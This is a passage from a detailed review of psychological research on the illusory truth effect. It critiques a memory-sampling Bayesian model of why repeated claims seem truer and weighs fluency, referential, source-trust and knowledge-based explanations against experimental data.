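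Suppose the closure rumour would make up 20 per cent of what neighbours say about the factory if it were not closing, and the listener is trying to estimate this 0.2. After 27 repetitions, the rumour makes up 52 per cent of the statements that come to mind. Each time the rumour comes to mind, it adds 0.2/0.52, or 0.38, to the sum, while any other statement adds 1.67. The average is 0.52 × 0.38 + 0.48 × 1.67 = 1, because the rumour's lower weight exactly offsets how much more often it comes to mind.

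The estimate differs from 0.2 because the right side of the formula doesn't include the claim u. The memory model of Shi and colleagues weights each recalled item by how well it explains the present observation. Madhyastha's formula has no such term, so the listener would arrive at the same estimate whichever claim they were judging. It is also unclear why the listener would need a sample. Each term requires S(uᵢ | w) for a remembered statement, and a listener who can calculate that could also calculate S(u | w) for the claim itself.

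With few draws, the estimates scatter around 1, and this noise can shift the posterior slightly. If the listener starts at even odds, estimates the false case from five draws and knows the true case exactly, belief in the rumour averages 0.51 after 27 repetitions. But noise in the estimate for the true case would lower belief, so sampling noise does not generally explain why repetition persuades.

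The third step of the argument gets the direction of the effect wrong. If a claim seems more likely to be made when it is false, Bayes' rule lowers belief in it. In the first factory example, likelihoods of 0.6 for a closure and 0.2 otherwise gave a belief of 0.43. Raising the 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the belief to 0.27. Madhyastha gets the direction right elsewhere in the paper, where recalling many false claims inflates the same likelihood and makes the listener more sceptical.

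Leaving out the division by q doesn't make the argument work either. A listener who treated the rumour's share of the draws as its probability would raise the 0.2 to 0.52, as Madhyastha intends. But the rumour is just as salient when the listener imagines that the factory is closing, so the 0.6 also rises, to 0.87. Because the smaller probability grows by the larger factor, the rumour becomes weaker evidence of a closure, and belief in the closure falls from 0.43 to 0.29.

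### Why recalling a claim might count as evidence

The model works better if people sample memories for or against the claim, rather than things a speaker might have said. As in the earlier examples, let f be 1 for a supporting memory and 0 for an opposing one. Salience can then distort belief if people draw a small self-normalised sample, use no weights, or use the wrong weights. Madhyastha's sum needs f because each of its terms is a weight, so dividing it by the sum of the weights would always give 1.

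This repair raises the question of why someone would treat the memory of reading a claim as support for it, which the original argument does not address. The memory itself shows only that the claim exists. One possible reason is that people mostly say things they have grounds to believe, so an assertion is weak evidence that it is true. That would justify some trust after the first exposure, but not more trust after the ninth unless the person also double counts reports that share a source.

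Another possibility is that evidence is more persuasive when it comes from memory. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010), in *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling*, gave 257 people 24 statements of fact, some of them false. One was that roses need 20 minutes of sunlight a day. Participants then judged related conclusions, such as whether roses can grow with very little sunlight. Three groups saw each fact alongside the conclusion. The control group was seeing the fact for the first time, while the other two had already read it once or three times. A fourth group had read the facts once and judged the conclusions from memory.

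Ozubko and Fugelsang measured how far seeing the facts moved these judgments from the ratings of people who had not seen the facts. The memory group's judgments moved 0.74 standard deviations further than the control group's, and 0.48 further than those of people reading the facts for the second time. The effect was about as large as for people reading them for the fourth time. The memory group later recognised 93 per cent of the facts, so forgetting was not a problem.

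However, Ozubko and Fugelsang had told all participants to treat the facts as true. This instruction gave participants a reason to rely on their memories, which the sampling model does not provide. The experiment shows that people rely heavily on evidence they have to recall, but not that they take recalling a claim as a sign of its truth. Ozubko and Fugelsang suggest that information from memory is easier to process, an explanation that would not require people to sample memories. Also, in most studies of illusory truth, the claim is on the screen when people judge it, so they don't have to recall it.

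### Belief after 1, 9 and 27 repetitions

Suppose that a remembered exposure does count as support. As before, 20 per cent of the memories that bear on a false claim support it and 80 per cent oppose it. Repetition multiplies the salience of the supporting memories by φ = 1 + log(1 + r), where r is the number of repetitions, and emotion and recency are set to zero. Repetition here makes supporting memories easier to recall without adding to their number, which keeps the effect of salience apart from that of storing extra copies. A person who uses no weights will on average believe the claim to the degree

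0.2φ / (0.2φ + 0.8).

A person with correct weights gives each supporting memory 1/φ as much weight as an opposing one. The table shows the average belief for both, assuming independent draws.

| Repetitions | Salience | No weights, any N | Correct weights, N = 2 | Correct weights, N = 5 | Correct weights, N = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
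| 9 | 3.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 27 | 4.33 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Without weights, 27 repetitions raise belief by 32 percentage points, compared with only 5 percentage points with correct weights and five draws. Small samples can therefore produce an illusory truth effect even when people correctly adjust for salience, but the effect would be large only if they consulted just one or two memories.

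For large N, the standard formula for the bias of a self-normalised estimate gives a rise of about 0.205/N after 27 repetitions. *Origins of the Asymptotic Bias of SNIS* (2026) traces this formula to a 1988 thesis by Timothy Hesterberg, who warned that the actual bias of such estimates may be infinite or undefined. That can't happen here, because every answer lies between 0 and 1.

The numbers 9 and 27 come from *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), where they were the largest used in the two experiments. In the second, 57 adults saw trivia statements up to 27 times and rated their truth a week later on a six-point scale. Average ratings were 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 after one showing, 4.78 after nine and 4.87 after 27. The first showing produced half of the total rise, compared with about 30 per cent in the repaired model. Madhyastha's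 salience formula may therefore rise too slowly at first. The comparison is rough, because a truth rating is not a probability. It also can't show whether people use weights, because the first repetition accounts for about 30 per cent of the model's rise both without weights and with five weighted draws.

The change in belief also depends on the starting belief. Without weights, repetition multiplies the odds by φ whatever they were beforehand. After 27 repetitions, belief in a claim with 20 per cent support rises to 52 per cent, but belief in one with 1 per cent support rises only to about 4 per cent. *Modeling the Link between the Plausibility of Statements and the Illusory Truth*, which develops a separate Bayesian model, notes that studies disagree about whether repetition affects judgments of highly implausible statements. A study that compared average ratings could easily miss a three-percentage-point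 rise, even if repetition had multiplied the odds by the same factor as for more plausible claims.

### What more time or higher stakes should do

The two versions of the repaired model differ most clearly in what they predict when people think harder. If people weight their memories correctly but draw only a few, anything that makes them draw more should shrink the repetition effect. If they use no weights, drawing more should not change the average effect.

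Higher stakes should lead a resource-rational person to draw more samples from memory. If each draw carries a penalty c, the best sample size is σ/√c. If the penalty for errors is s times as large, it becomes σ · √(s/c), so quadrupling the stakes doubles the number of draws. For a person with correct weights who has seen a claim 27 times, going from five draws to ten lowers average belief from 0.25 to 0.22, which removes more than half of the effect of repetition. For a person without weights, average belief stays at 0.52.

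There is some evidence that people vary their effort in this way. Lieder and colleagues point out that people show probability matching when stakes are low but move towards always choosing the better option as stakes rise, as they would if they were drawing larger samples. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) studied anchoring, in which people start from an initial number and adjust it too little. In two experiments, people adjusted more when the penalty for errors was higher and less when the penalty for taking time was higher. But adjusting a number may not involve drawing memories, so the anchoring results are stronger evidence for the general assumption about effort than for the sampling account of repetition.

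Small changes in stakes may not lead people to draw more than one sample. Vul et al. (2014) calculated how many samples a person should draw when choosing between two options, if each sample takes time that could go towards further choices. When an error loses as much as a correct answer earns, one sample is best unless acting on a decision takes at least about ten times as long as drawing a sample. At N = 1 the weights have no effect, and both versions predict a belief of 0.52 after 27 repetitions. If people drew only one sample throughout an experiment, it would find the same repetition effect at every level of stakes, even if they had the correct weights.

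People may also correct for repetition too little. Suppose supporting memories are 4.33 times as salient as opposing ones, but people treat them as only twice as salient. Average belief is then 0.52 with one draw and 0.38 with five, and it never falls below 0.35 however many draws they take. Extra time would reduce the repetition effect without removing it. A partial reduction could therefore come from correct weights and too few draws, or from weights that remain wrong however long people think.

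| What changes when people judge the claim | Correct weights, few draws | No weights | Weights that correct too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time, more effort or higher stakes | Effect shrinks towards zero | Average effect stays the same; answers scatter less | Effect shrinks, then levels off |
| Hurry or distraction | Effect grows | Average effect stays the same; answers scatter more | Effect grows |
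| Usable information about how repetition affects recall | Little change | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks |
| More repetitions | Effect grows by smaller and smaller steps | Same | Same |

Individual answers could also help distinguish the two versions. With correct weights and five draws, about one judgment in 26 rests only on supporting memories, which makes the person certain of the claim. Excluding these judgments would lower average belief after 27 repetitions from 0.25 to 0.22. The small-sample version therefore predicts that a few people will be extremely overconfident about any one claim, while the version without weights predicts that most answers will move upwards.

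These predictions apply to the test phase. Extra effort in the exposure phase could reduce the effect under either version, because it might change what people store, for instance by making them notice that a statement is false. Besides allowing more draws from memory, extra time in the test phase might let people work out the answer from other knowledge or remember that the claim came from an unreliable source. A smaller effect after longer thought would therefore fit the small-sample version but not prove it.

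The contrast also assumes that people can recall the same memory more than once. If they recalled each of a hundred memories exactly once, salience would affect only the order of recall, and even someone who didn't weight the memories would correctly count 20 supporting ones. Such an exhaustive search seems unlikely for a trivia statement that people judge in seconds. It would also give the wrong count if each repetition had left a separate memory, since the person would count every copy.

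### Sorting true claims from false ones

Madhyastha tested the original model on 5,000 fact-checked claims from each of two collections. For every claim, the program computed the beliefs of nine simulated listeners with different limits. A statistical classifier then used these beliefs to predict the fact-checkers' verdicts.

A separate comparison changed one limit at a time on LIAR, a collection of statements graded by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The correlation between the model's beliefs and the truth labels was 0.526 with N = 25 and 0.528 with N = 1,000. The sampling error of each correlation is about 0.01, so this comparison gives no sign that sample size mattered. This result would be expected from the cancellation, since the estimated likelihood averages 1 in both cases and belief depends almost entirely on the prior.

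Removing prior compression lowered the correlation to 0.462, and Madhyastha concludes that compression is the only limit that has a substantial effect. But a version with no compression, a recursion depth of zero and 1,000 draws scored 0.527, so the drop must also depend on the depth or the sample size. Madhyastha does not report the combination of settings that would show which.

These tests also did not measure how often anyone had encountered a claim. For LIAR, the repetition count was the number of false or mostly false statements on the speaker's record. For MultiFC, the other collection, it was a proxy based on the length of the claim, with shorter claims counted as more repeated. The speaker's record also supplied the prior for LIAR, so a poor record lowered the prior while raising the supposed repetition count. Madhyastha acknowledges that the two signals can mask each other.

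In a smaller test on 50 LIAR claims, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed several parts of the calculation. It simulated what an average news reader would recall on seeing each claim, producing three remembered claims, each with a judgment of whether it was true. Average belief in false claims was 0.284 with the language model and 0.454 without it. Belief in true claims differed much less, at 0.522 with the model and 0.563 without it. The simulated memories included more false items when the claim itself was false, with a correlation of 0.562.

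Madhyastha takes this correlation as evidence that the memory mechanism works as the theory predicts. But the simulated memories made the model less likely to believe false claims, whereas the illusory truth effect makes people more likely to believe them. The test included no repetition, and the salience ratings in this version included novelty, which repetition would reduce. The language model also supplied the prior and judged how plausible each claim was, so we can't attribute the fall in belief to memory alone. It may also have learned PolitiFact's verdicts in training. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which uses language models to simulate social media, finds that repetition effects depend on the model. This is another reason not to treat simulated memories as a substitute for people's memories.

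Even a perfect score on these collections would not show that the model describes human belief. A good classifier gives false claims low probabilities, but a model of illusory truth has to give a false claim a higher probability when it is repeated than when it is new. A model that reproduces this error well may therefore classify claims less accurately. Hassan and Barber used only true statements, because earlier studies had found that repetition raises belief in unfamiliar true and false statements equally. They found a large repetition effect, but a correlation between belief and truth labels can't be computed for their data because all the labels are the same.

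Testing whether the model describes people would require using their own judgments, as *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* did for its listener model. The researcher would show each statement to some participants in advance but not to others, as Hassan and Barber did, so that differences between statements could not explain the result. Participants would also need to rate something other than truth, such as how important or likeable a statement is. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* points out that repetition can raise these ratings too, and that most studies do not check whether the effect is specific to truth.

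## Other explanations of why repetition raises belief

The repaired sampling model assumes that remembering a claim counts in its favour. Psychologists have proposed several other reasons why a repeated claim might seem truer, mostly without referring to small samples of memory. Some of these explanations could still describe what a person does when sampling memories, so evidence for them is not always evidence against sampling.

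### Ease of processing

Most researchers attribute the effect to fluency, the felt ease of processing a statement. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* describes how this works. People process a claim more quickly if they have encountered it before. They notice the ease but often not its cause, because they are more sensitive to their feelings than to where those feelings come from. They then take the ease as a sign of truth. This inference has some basis, since a coherent argument is also easier to follow than a muddled one.

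If repetition raises belief by making statements easier to process, then ease should also raise belief without repetition. Some experiments have found that people rate statements as truer when the colour of the print makes them easier to read, which memory of the claim could not explain. However, Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, describe the results for visual contrast and similar manipulations as mixed, while the effect of repetition is very robust.

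The account also has to explain why people read ease as a sign of truth rather than falsity. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that they learn the connection from experience, because true statements tend to be easier to process. If so, people should be able to learn the opposite connection from different experience. Unkelbach trained participants with false statements in easily legible colours and true ones in poorly legible colours. The effect of this training transferred to repetition, and participants then judged repeated statements to be less true than new ones. This is the best evidence that the feeling of ease has no fixed meaning. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) compare the feeling to any other cue that people can observe directly and use to judge something they can't.

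In later experiments, the reversal was harder to teach with repetition than with colour, and when colour and repetition varied independently, participants no longer applied what they had learned from colour to repetition. Repetition may therefore have effects besides making a statement easier to read, such as leaving a memory of it.

The effect of repetition also depends on the question people are answering. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* (Corneille et al., 2020) found that repetition made people more likely to take statements for fake news, whether or not the statements were factually true. When the question didn't mention fake news, repetition made statements seem less false. If ease of processing simply made people feel positive about a statement, repetition should not have made it seem more fake.

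In its pure form, the fluency account involves no sample of memories, and so no N, because the person relies on a feeling about the sentence on the screen. But the two processes could operate together. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, separate the controlled contribution of recollection from the automatic contribution of fluency. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* uses a diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough to answer "true" or "false". In an experiment with 75 people, repetition made evidence accumulate faster, shortened the part of the response time not spent on deciding, and gave "true" a head start. The faster accumulation could come from memories arriving one at a time, and the shorter non-decision time from easier reading.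 Memory sampling doesn't explain the head start, because it is there before any evidence arrives.

### Links between remembered concepts

Unkelbach and Rom (2017) argue in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect* that repetition raises belief by linking related memories. Suppose someone hears that the factory is closing because its owner lost a shipping contract. The words bring to mind what the listener already knows about the factory, the owner and the contract. The theory calls these memories the statement's references, and the statement seems true if it has many references that fit together. The listener may never have connected the owner with shipping before, but hearing the statement creates that link, so the references are already connected when the statement is repeated. If the references contradict each other, repetition should do little to raise belief.

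The theory implies that repeating some statements should also raise belief in unrepeated statements that draw on the same links. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, found this for inferences. For example, someone who has read that river A is longer than river B, and that B is longer than river C, should find it more believable that A is longer than C. People also found mistaken inferences, where no such chain connected the original statements, more believable than new statements.

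The mistaken inferences are harder to interpret. They could mean that loose associations are enough to make a statement seem coherent. But an inferred statement reuses words that people have recently read, which makes it easier to process, and this fluency would raise belief in both valid and invalid inferences. A better test would rearrange the same words into a statement that contradicts the originals. If fluency raises belief, the familiar words should still make the statement seem truer, while the referential theory implies that the conflicting links should make it seem less true.

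People could make the judgment this theory describes by sampling memories. They would count references that fit the claim as evidence for it and references that clash as evidence against it, and if they checked only a few, they would be estimating the balance. This would also fill a gap in the sampling account, because a past exposure could support a claim through the link it created, even if the person didn't treat the memory as testimony. But if all the references become active at once, as the theory's description of a network suggests, there is no small sample to cause errors.

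### Trust in the source

Repetition might raise belief because it is evidence that a statement is true. In the preprint *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Orchinik, Rand and Bhui argue that believing repeated statements more makes people more accurate when their sources usually tell the truth but sometimes make mistakes.

Suppose a source makes m statements, choosing each from z possible true statements and w possible false ones. Its credibility, α, is how many times more likely it is to choose any given true statement than any given false one. The chance that a particular statement from this source is the claim in question is then

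α / (zα + w) if the claim is true, and 1 / (zα + w) if it is false.

The first is α times the second, so each time a listener hears the claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by α. Each time the source says something else, the odds fall slightly, because a credible source would have been more likely to mention the claim if it were true.

Suppose a local newspaper can print 50 true and 50 false statements about the factory, and α is 2, so two thirds of what it prints is true. A reader initially gives some claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, then reads 100 statements. The probability of the claim should be 34 per cent if the newspaper never printed it, 51 per cent if it printed it once, 67 per cent if twice, 81 per cent if three times and 89 per cent if four times. Later repetitions add less than earlier ones, and people should believe new claims less than they otherwise would.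 Orchinik and colleagues say their model reproduces both of these known findings and a third, that the effects are larger for implausible statements.

If the source never made mistakes, hearing a claim once would be enough to establish it, and repetition would add nothing. If α were 1, repetition would carry no information, and if α were below 1, each repetition should lower belief. The argument also assumes that the source makes a new choice each time. Counting a reprint of yesterday's story as new evidence would be correlation neglect.

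The preregistered experiment in the preprint had 4,947 participants, though a conference poster by Orchinik and colleagues that describes the design gives the number as 4,966. Participants went through 16 news headlines in three rounds, saying whether they would like, comment on or share them. Twelve of the 16 headlines were true in the high-quality condition and four in the low-quality condition. Participants then rated how much they believed 18 headlines on a 100-point scale. Six of these, three true and three false, were repeated from the earlier rounds. Repetition raised belief by 2.0 points on average, and the poster reports that source quality moderated this effect by 1.5 points. In the low-quality condition, most participants showed no effect, and some seemed to follow the opposite strategy of believing repeated headlines less.

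Participants seem to have judged the source as a whole. They weren't responding to how repetition and truth went together in the test. Half of the repeated headlines were true in both conditions, while three quarters of the new ones were true in the high-quality condition and a quarter in the low-quality one. Repetition was therefore a sign of falsehood in the high-quality condition and of truth in the low-quality one, the reverse of how participants treated it.

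The finding that most people showed no effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person rated only six repeated headlines. If someone's ratings vary by 30 points from one headline to the next, the difference between their repeated and new ratings has a standard error of 15. Even if repetition raised everyone's belief by three points, about 42 per cent of people would still show no increase. The difference between the group averages is much better evidence.

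In a second experiment, 2,484 people judged statements by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Participants' trust in the speaker predicted the size of the repetition effect better than the statement's plausibility, familiarity or interest did. Trust was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the two men's supporters could have contributed.

Schmidt and Heck's experiments provide a separate test. Before judging the statements, participants learned that most were true or that most were false. The table shows how many percentage points repetition added to the share of "true" answers, averaged over true and false statements, both known and unknown.

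| Experiment | Participants | Told that most were false | Told that most were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 170 | 9 | 9 |
| Small reward, with feedback | 208 | 5 | 10 |
| Larger reward | 240 | 4 | 11 |

When people were rewarded for accuracy, they relied on repetition less than half as much if they thought most statements were false. This supports the trust account and shows that people can change how they use repetition after the exposure phase. But in the third experiment, repetition still raised belief even though participants thought only a quarter of the statements were true. A listener who followed the model would probably have lowered their belief in the repeated statements.

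Bell and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found a similar illusory-truth effect whether advertising exposure was low or high. If people adjusted readily to unreliable surroundings, more advertising should have weakened the effect. Trust may also result partly from repetition. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports that a source gains credibility by repeating itself, so a dishonest source could build the trust that then makes its repetitions persuasive.

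The trust account is compatible with memory sampling because it describes what people should conclude, not how they reach the conclusion. A listener could recall a few occasions on which they met the claim and count each for or against it depending on the source. The sampling account needs a rule like this to predict that source quality matters. But part of the effect would then not be a bias, since people would be right to count the memory of a trustworthy source as evidence.

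### Whether knowledge or fluency comes first

People often already know whether a statement is true. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition raised belief even when participants knew better, and compared two models of how this happens. In both, K is the probability of retrieving the correct answer, F is the probability of answering "true" because of fluency, and G is the probability of guessing "true" when neither knowledge nor fluency decides. In the knowledge-first model, fluency matters only if retrieval fails. In the fluency-first model, people consult their knowledge only if fluency hasn't already settled the answer. The probability of calling a false statement true is

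(1 − K) · [F + (1 − F) · G] with knowledge first, and

F + (1 − F) · (1 − K) · G with fluency first.

Suppose that K is 0.8, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. The models then give these rates of "true" answers:

| Statement | New, both models | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| False | 10% | 12% | 28% |

Researchers can distinguish the models only by testing statements that people know well to be false. Fazio and colleagues found that their data favoured the fluency-first model, and concluded that people sometimes neglect what they know.

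Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that this test could not decide between the two models. Fazio and colleagues had counted a falsehood as known if 60 per cent of people in an earlier study answered correctly. Their knowledge-first model also assumed that people are as good at rejecting falsehoods as at confirming truths. Shechter and Klauer think rejection is harder, because a false statement is a poorer reminder of the relevant fact and the person must also notice the mismatch. When Schmidt and Heck dropped the assumption of equal ability, the knowledge-first model fitted the 2015 data well, with an estimated K of 0.68 for known truths and 0.26 for known falsehoods. Shechter and Klauer compared revised versions of the two models on seven existing data sets and found that neither was clearly better.

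Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments with 324 people in total. In the first, 198 people judged whether statements were true. Repetition raised "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for blatant ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model did not, even when they let repetition have a weaker effect on the fluency of blatant falsehoods.

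In the second experiment, 126 students saw a cue before each statement. For example, before reading that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, some read that helicopters need fuel while gliders don't, and others read something irrelevant. The helpful cues made people much more accurate but did not reduce the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model still fitted better than its rival, but it did not fit well, partly because repetition affected true statements more than false ones, contrary to both models. The evidence for the knowledge-first model therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

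Schmidt and Heck's three experiments instead give tentative support to the view that fluency overrides knowledge. If it does, repetition should make people worse at telling truths from falsehoods, shrinking the gap between how often they call each "true". If fluency only influences people who don't know the answer, the gap should stay the same, provided people know truths and falsehoods equally well. Among participants in the third experiment who expected mostly true statements, the gap for known statements shrank from about 52 percentage points to 44 with repetition. A knowledge-first model in which people know falsehoods less well can also produce some shrinkage, and Schmidt and Heck could not reject this model at the strict threshold they had set in advance. They also found that F changed with the share of statements participants believed to be true, so it may not measure fluency alone.

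Memory sampling could produce either order. Knowledge would come first if a person stopped searching once they recalled a decisive fact, and used weaker memories only if no such fact came up. A person who answered from a single memory would match the fluency-first formula exactly, even if they ignored how easy the claim was to process. With probability F, they would recall having read the claim and answer "true". Otherwise they would recall something else and answer as they would have without the repetition.

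### How the effect depends on plausibility

If that single-memory sampler labels a new statement true with probability b, repetition raises that probability by F · (1 − b). The least believable claims should therefore gain the most. In the earlier sampling example without weights, repetition instead multiplied the odds, so claims with very little support gained only a few percentage points. Measuring the effect at different levels of plausibility could distinguish these two versions of sampling.

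Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, provide a way to do this. They build on simulations by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, in which each statement has a hidden plausibility p. A person's impression of the statement varies randomly around p with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the person answers "true" if the impression is above 0.5. If repetition adds an amount m to plausibility, the probabilities of answering "true" are

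Φ((p − 0.5) / 0.5) for a new statement, and

Φ((p + m − 0.5) / 0.5) for a repeated one,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The second formula assumes that m is the same for every statement. Three alternative models make the boost larger for plausible statements, for implausible ones, or for those in the middle. Aktepe and Heck's Bayesian version adds terms for differences between people and between statements, and fits all four models directly to individual answers.

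The estimate of m from Fazio, Rand and Pennycook's data was 0.068. If we ignore the terms for individual differences, an m of this size would raise the rate of "true" answers from 50 to 55 per cent, from 5 to 6.6 per cent, or from 1 to 1.4 per cent. A gain as small as the last would be easy to miss, though Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille found in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* that repetition raises belief even in highly implausible statements.

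Aktepe and Heck compared the models with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. The data favoured the constant boost over the boost for middling statements by a factor of 56, and over the other two models by more than a thousand. A second data set, from Nadarevic and colleagues, also clearly favoured the constant boost. The first result depends on what the models assume in advance about the size of m. Aktepe and Heck had adjusted these assumptions so that all four models predicted a similar average effect. When they used the same assumption about m for every model, the factor of 56 fell below 2, and in one case the data slightly favoured the boost for middling statements. The second data set still clearly favoured the constant boost.

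This pattern counts against the single-memory sampler. If repetition raised a 50 per cent rate to 55 per cent in that model, it would raise a 5 per cent rate to about 15 per cent, not 6.6. Aktepe and Heck did not test that model, but the most similar of the four they did test, which gives implausible statements a larger boost, fit both data sets poorly.

The pattern doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is correct. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook derived the constant boost from fluency, but the trust model and unweighted sampling both multiply the odds by a constant, which produces almost the same pattern. An odds multiplier that raised 50 per cent to 55 would raise 1 per cent to 1.2, whereas a constant boost would raise it to 1.4. Aktepe and Heck point out that data can't establish the exact curve relating hidden plausibility to answers, so even an experiment large enough to detect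 that difference would not show which process was responsible.

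## Whether the repetition effect behaves like a small-sample effect

Extra time to think should shrink the repetition effect if people consult too few memories, but not if they fail to correct for salience. Psychologists have varied time, rewards, distraction and delay in experiments on illusory truth, and some of the results help decide between the two explanations.

### Time to judge

In their meta-analysis, Ye and colleagues estimated the overall effect at 0.37 standard deviations. They also compared studies by how long participants had to judge each statement. The effect was 0.42 with five seconds or less, 0.27 with more than five seconds, and 0.37 when participants set their own pace. None of these differences was statistically reliable.

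This is a weak test of sample size. The gap between 0.42 and 0.27 has a margin of error of about 0.37, so extra time could modestly increase the illusion, eliminate it, or have any effect in between. Self-paced judgments also aren't necessarily slow, since people often make them within about four seconds. And Ye and colleagues assumed that a study was self-paced if its authors didn't mention timing.

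Standardising the effect hides part of what the sampling models predict. Ye and colleagues divide the difference in ratings between repeated and new statements by the spread of the ratings. If all the spread came from sampling, drawing four times as many memories would cut the small-sample bias to a quarter but also halve the spread, so the standardised effect would fall only by half. For someone who uses no weights, the same increase in memories would leave the raw effect unchanged and double the standardised effect.

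Experiments that randomly assign people to different time limits are more informative. Psychologists at the University of Mannheim ran three. In one, 70 students had three seconds to read each statement, then either had to answer within 0.65 seconds or could think for as long as they liked. The hurried group took 0.35 seconds on average and the others 2.3. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers from 51 to 61 per cent, with no reliable difference between the groups. In another, 149 people listened to statements through headphones. Half had one second to answer, and the rest had to wait a second before they could. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers by about 5 percentage points, and the time limit again made no reliable difference. A third experiment, with 98 people, based each person's deadline on their own speed, and again hurrying did not increase the effect.

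How well the headphone experiment tests the role of sample size depends on when people start recalling memories. If they start after hearing the whole statement, the unhurried group had between five and six times as long to recall. If the number of draws rose in proportion, correct weights would imply an effect of roughly 8.5 points for the hurried group and 1.5 for the unhurried group. The observed gap was at most about 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so a gap of 7 is unlikely. But the recordings lasted four seconds on average, and people may start recalling while they listen. In that case the unhurried group had only about 40 per cent more time, and the predicted gap of less than 2 points would be too small to detect. The results are also consistent with people drawing only one memory, however long they have.

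True-or-false answers cause a further problem, because these calculations assume that people say "true" with a probability equal to their belief. Suppose instead that people follow the majority of the memories they recall, without weighting them, and that each draw has a 63 per cent chance of producing a supporting memory. They would say "true" 63 per cent of the time after one draw and 73 per cent after five. Thinking for longer would then increase the apparent effect of repetition, even though the average share of supporting memories stayed the same.

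### Money, distraction and ability

In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) showed 321 participants 60 statements for 1.5 seconds each, then mixed these with 60 new ones and asked which were true. One group gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each mistake, so they could earn up to €12. The stakes were half as large for a second group, and a third received only the basic fee.

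Repetition raised the share of "true" answers from 51 to 63 per cent. The average effect was 12.1 percentage points with a reward and 13.4 without one. An exploratory test of this difference gave a p-value of 0.048, but the published averages and the variation between people imply a value nearer 0.5. Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that any effect of incentives is probably minimal.

However, the rewards made people only about 13 per cent slower, raising the average time from 3.8 to 4.3 seconds. If the number of draws rose by the same proportion, the effect under correct weights would fall from 13.4 points to about 11.9. This is close to the observed 12.1, and the change is much too small for the experiment to detect. The result shows that moderate rewards don't prevent the illusion, but it provides little evidence about how many memories people use.

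The overall size of the effect is more useful. Participants called about half of the new statements true, so suppose that half of their relevant memories supported each statement. To produce an effect of this size without weights, one exposure would have to make supporting memories about 1.7 times as salient, which happens to be the figure in Madhyastha's formula. With correct weights, it would have to make them 2.5 times as salient if people drew two memories and about five times as salient if they drew five. Seeing a trivia statement for 1.5 seconds seems unlikely to do that.

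Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016), in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, found that thinking carefully reduced the repetition effect. They told 113 students either to give their first intuitive judgment or to be careful and accurate. Half of each group also had to keep a string of eight characters in mind while judging. On a seven-point scale, repetition raised truth ratings by 1.03 points among careful students with nothing to memorise, and by an average of about 1.6 points in the other three groups.

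A larger sample of memories could explain this reduction, but other results fit less well. The students who were both intuitive and distracted should have shown the largest effect, yet theirs was about 1.4 points. In a second experiment, Garcia-Marques and colleagues varied how clearly the statements stood out from the background instead of repeating them. Careful, undistracted students rated the easier-to-read statements as less true than the others. Drawing more memories would not reverse the effect of legibility, but overcorrecting for ease of reading might. An unpublished experiment that compared careful and intuitive instructions found no difference in the repetition effect.

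Studies of divided attention have had mixed results. Garcia-Marques and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which the repetition effect grew when people were distracted while first reading the statements. Ly, Bernstein and Newman reported in 2024 that a secondary task can reduce the effect. To test whether recalling fewer memories makes the effect stronger, researchers would need to distract people during the test phase.

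People with greater cognitive ability might also be expected to draw more memories. De keersmaecker and colleagues tested this possibility indirectly in a series of large studies, and found that neither cognitive ability nor a preference for deliberation changed the size of the effect. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* explains why such null results can mislead. An experiment can detect a correlation with ability only if it measures each person's repetition effect reliably. With L repeated and L new statements, the reliability is

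γ² / (γ² + 2/L),

where γ is the standard deviation of the true effect across people, divided by the random variation in a single judgment. The median γ across the datasets analysed was 0.41. With 20 statements of each kind, this gives a reliability of 0.63, close to the median of 0.62 across the datasets. At that level, a true correlation of −0.30 with ability would appear as −0.24, even if the ability test were perfect. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. The null results therefore count against a strong link with ability but not against a weak one.

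### How belief grows with repetition

Hassan and Barber found that belief rises steeply at first and then levels off as a statement is repeated. In their experiment with up to nine showings, 51 people gave new statements an average truth rating of 3.76 out of 6. Ratings were 4.27 after one showing, about 4.5 after three, five or seven, and 4.69 after nine. In this experiment and the one with up to 27 showings, ratings followed the logarithm of one plus the number of showings more closely than the number itself.

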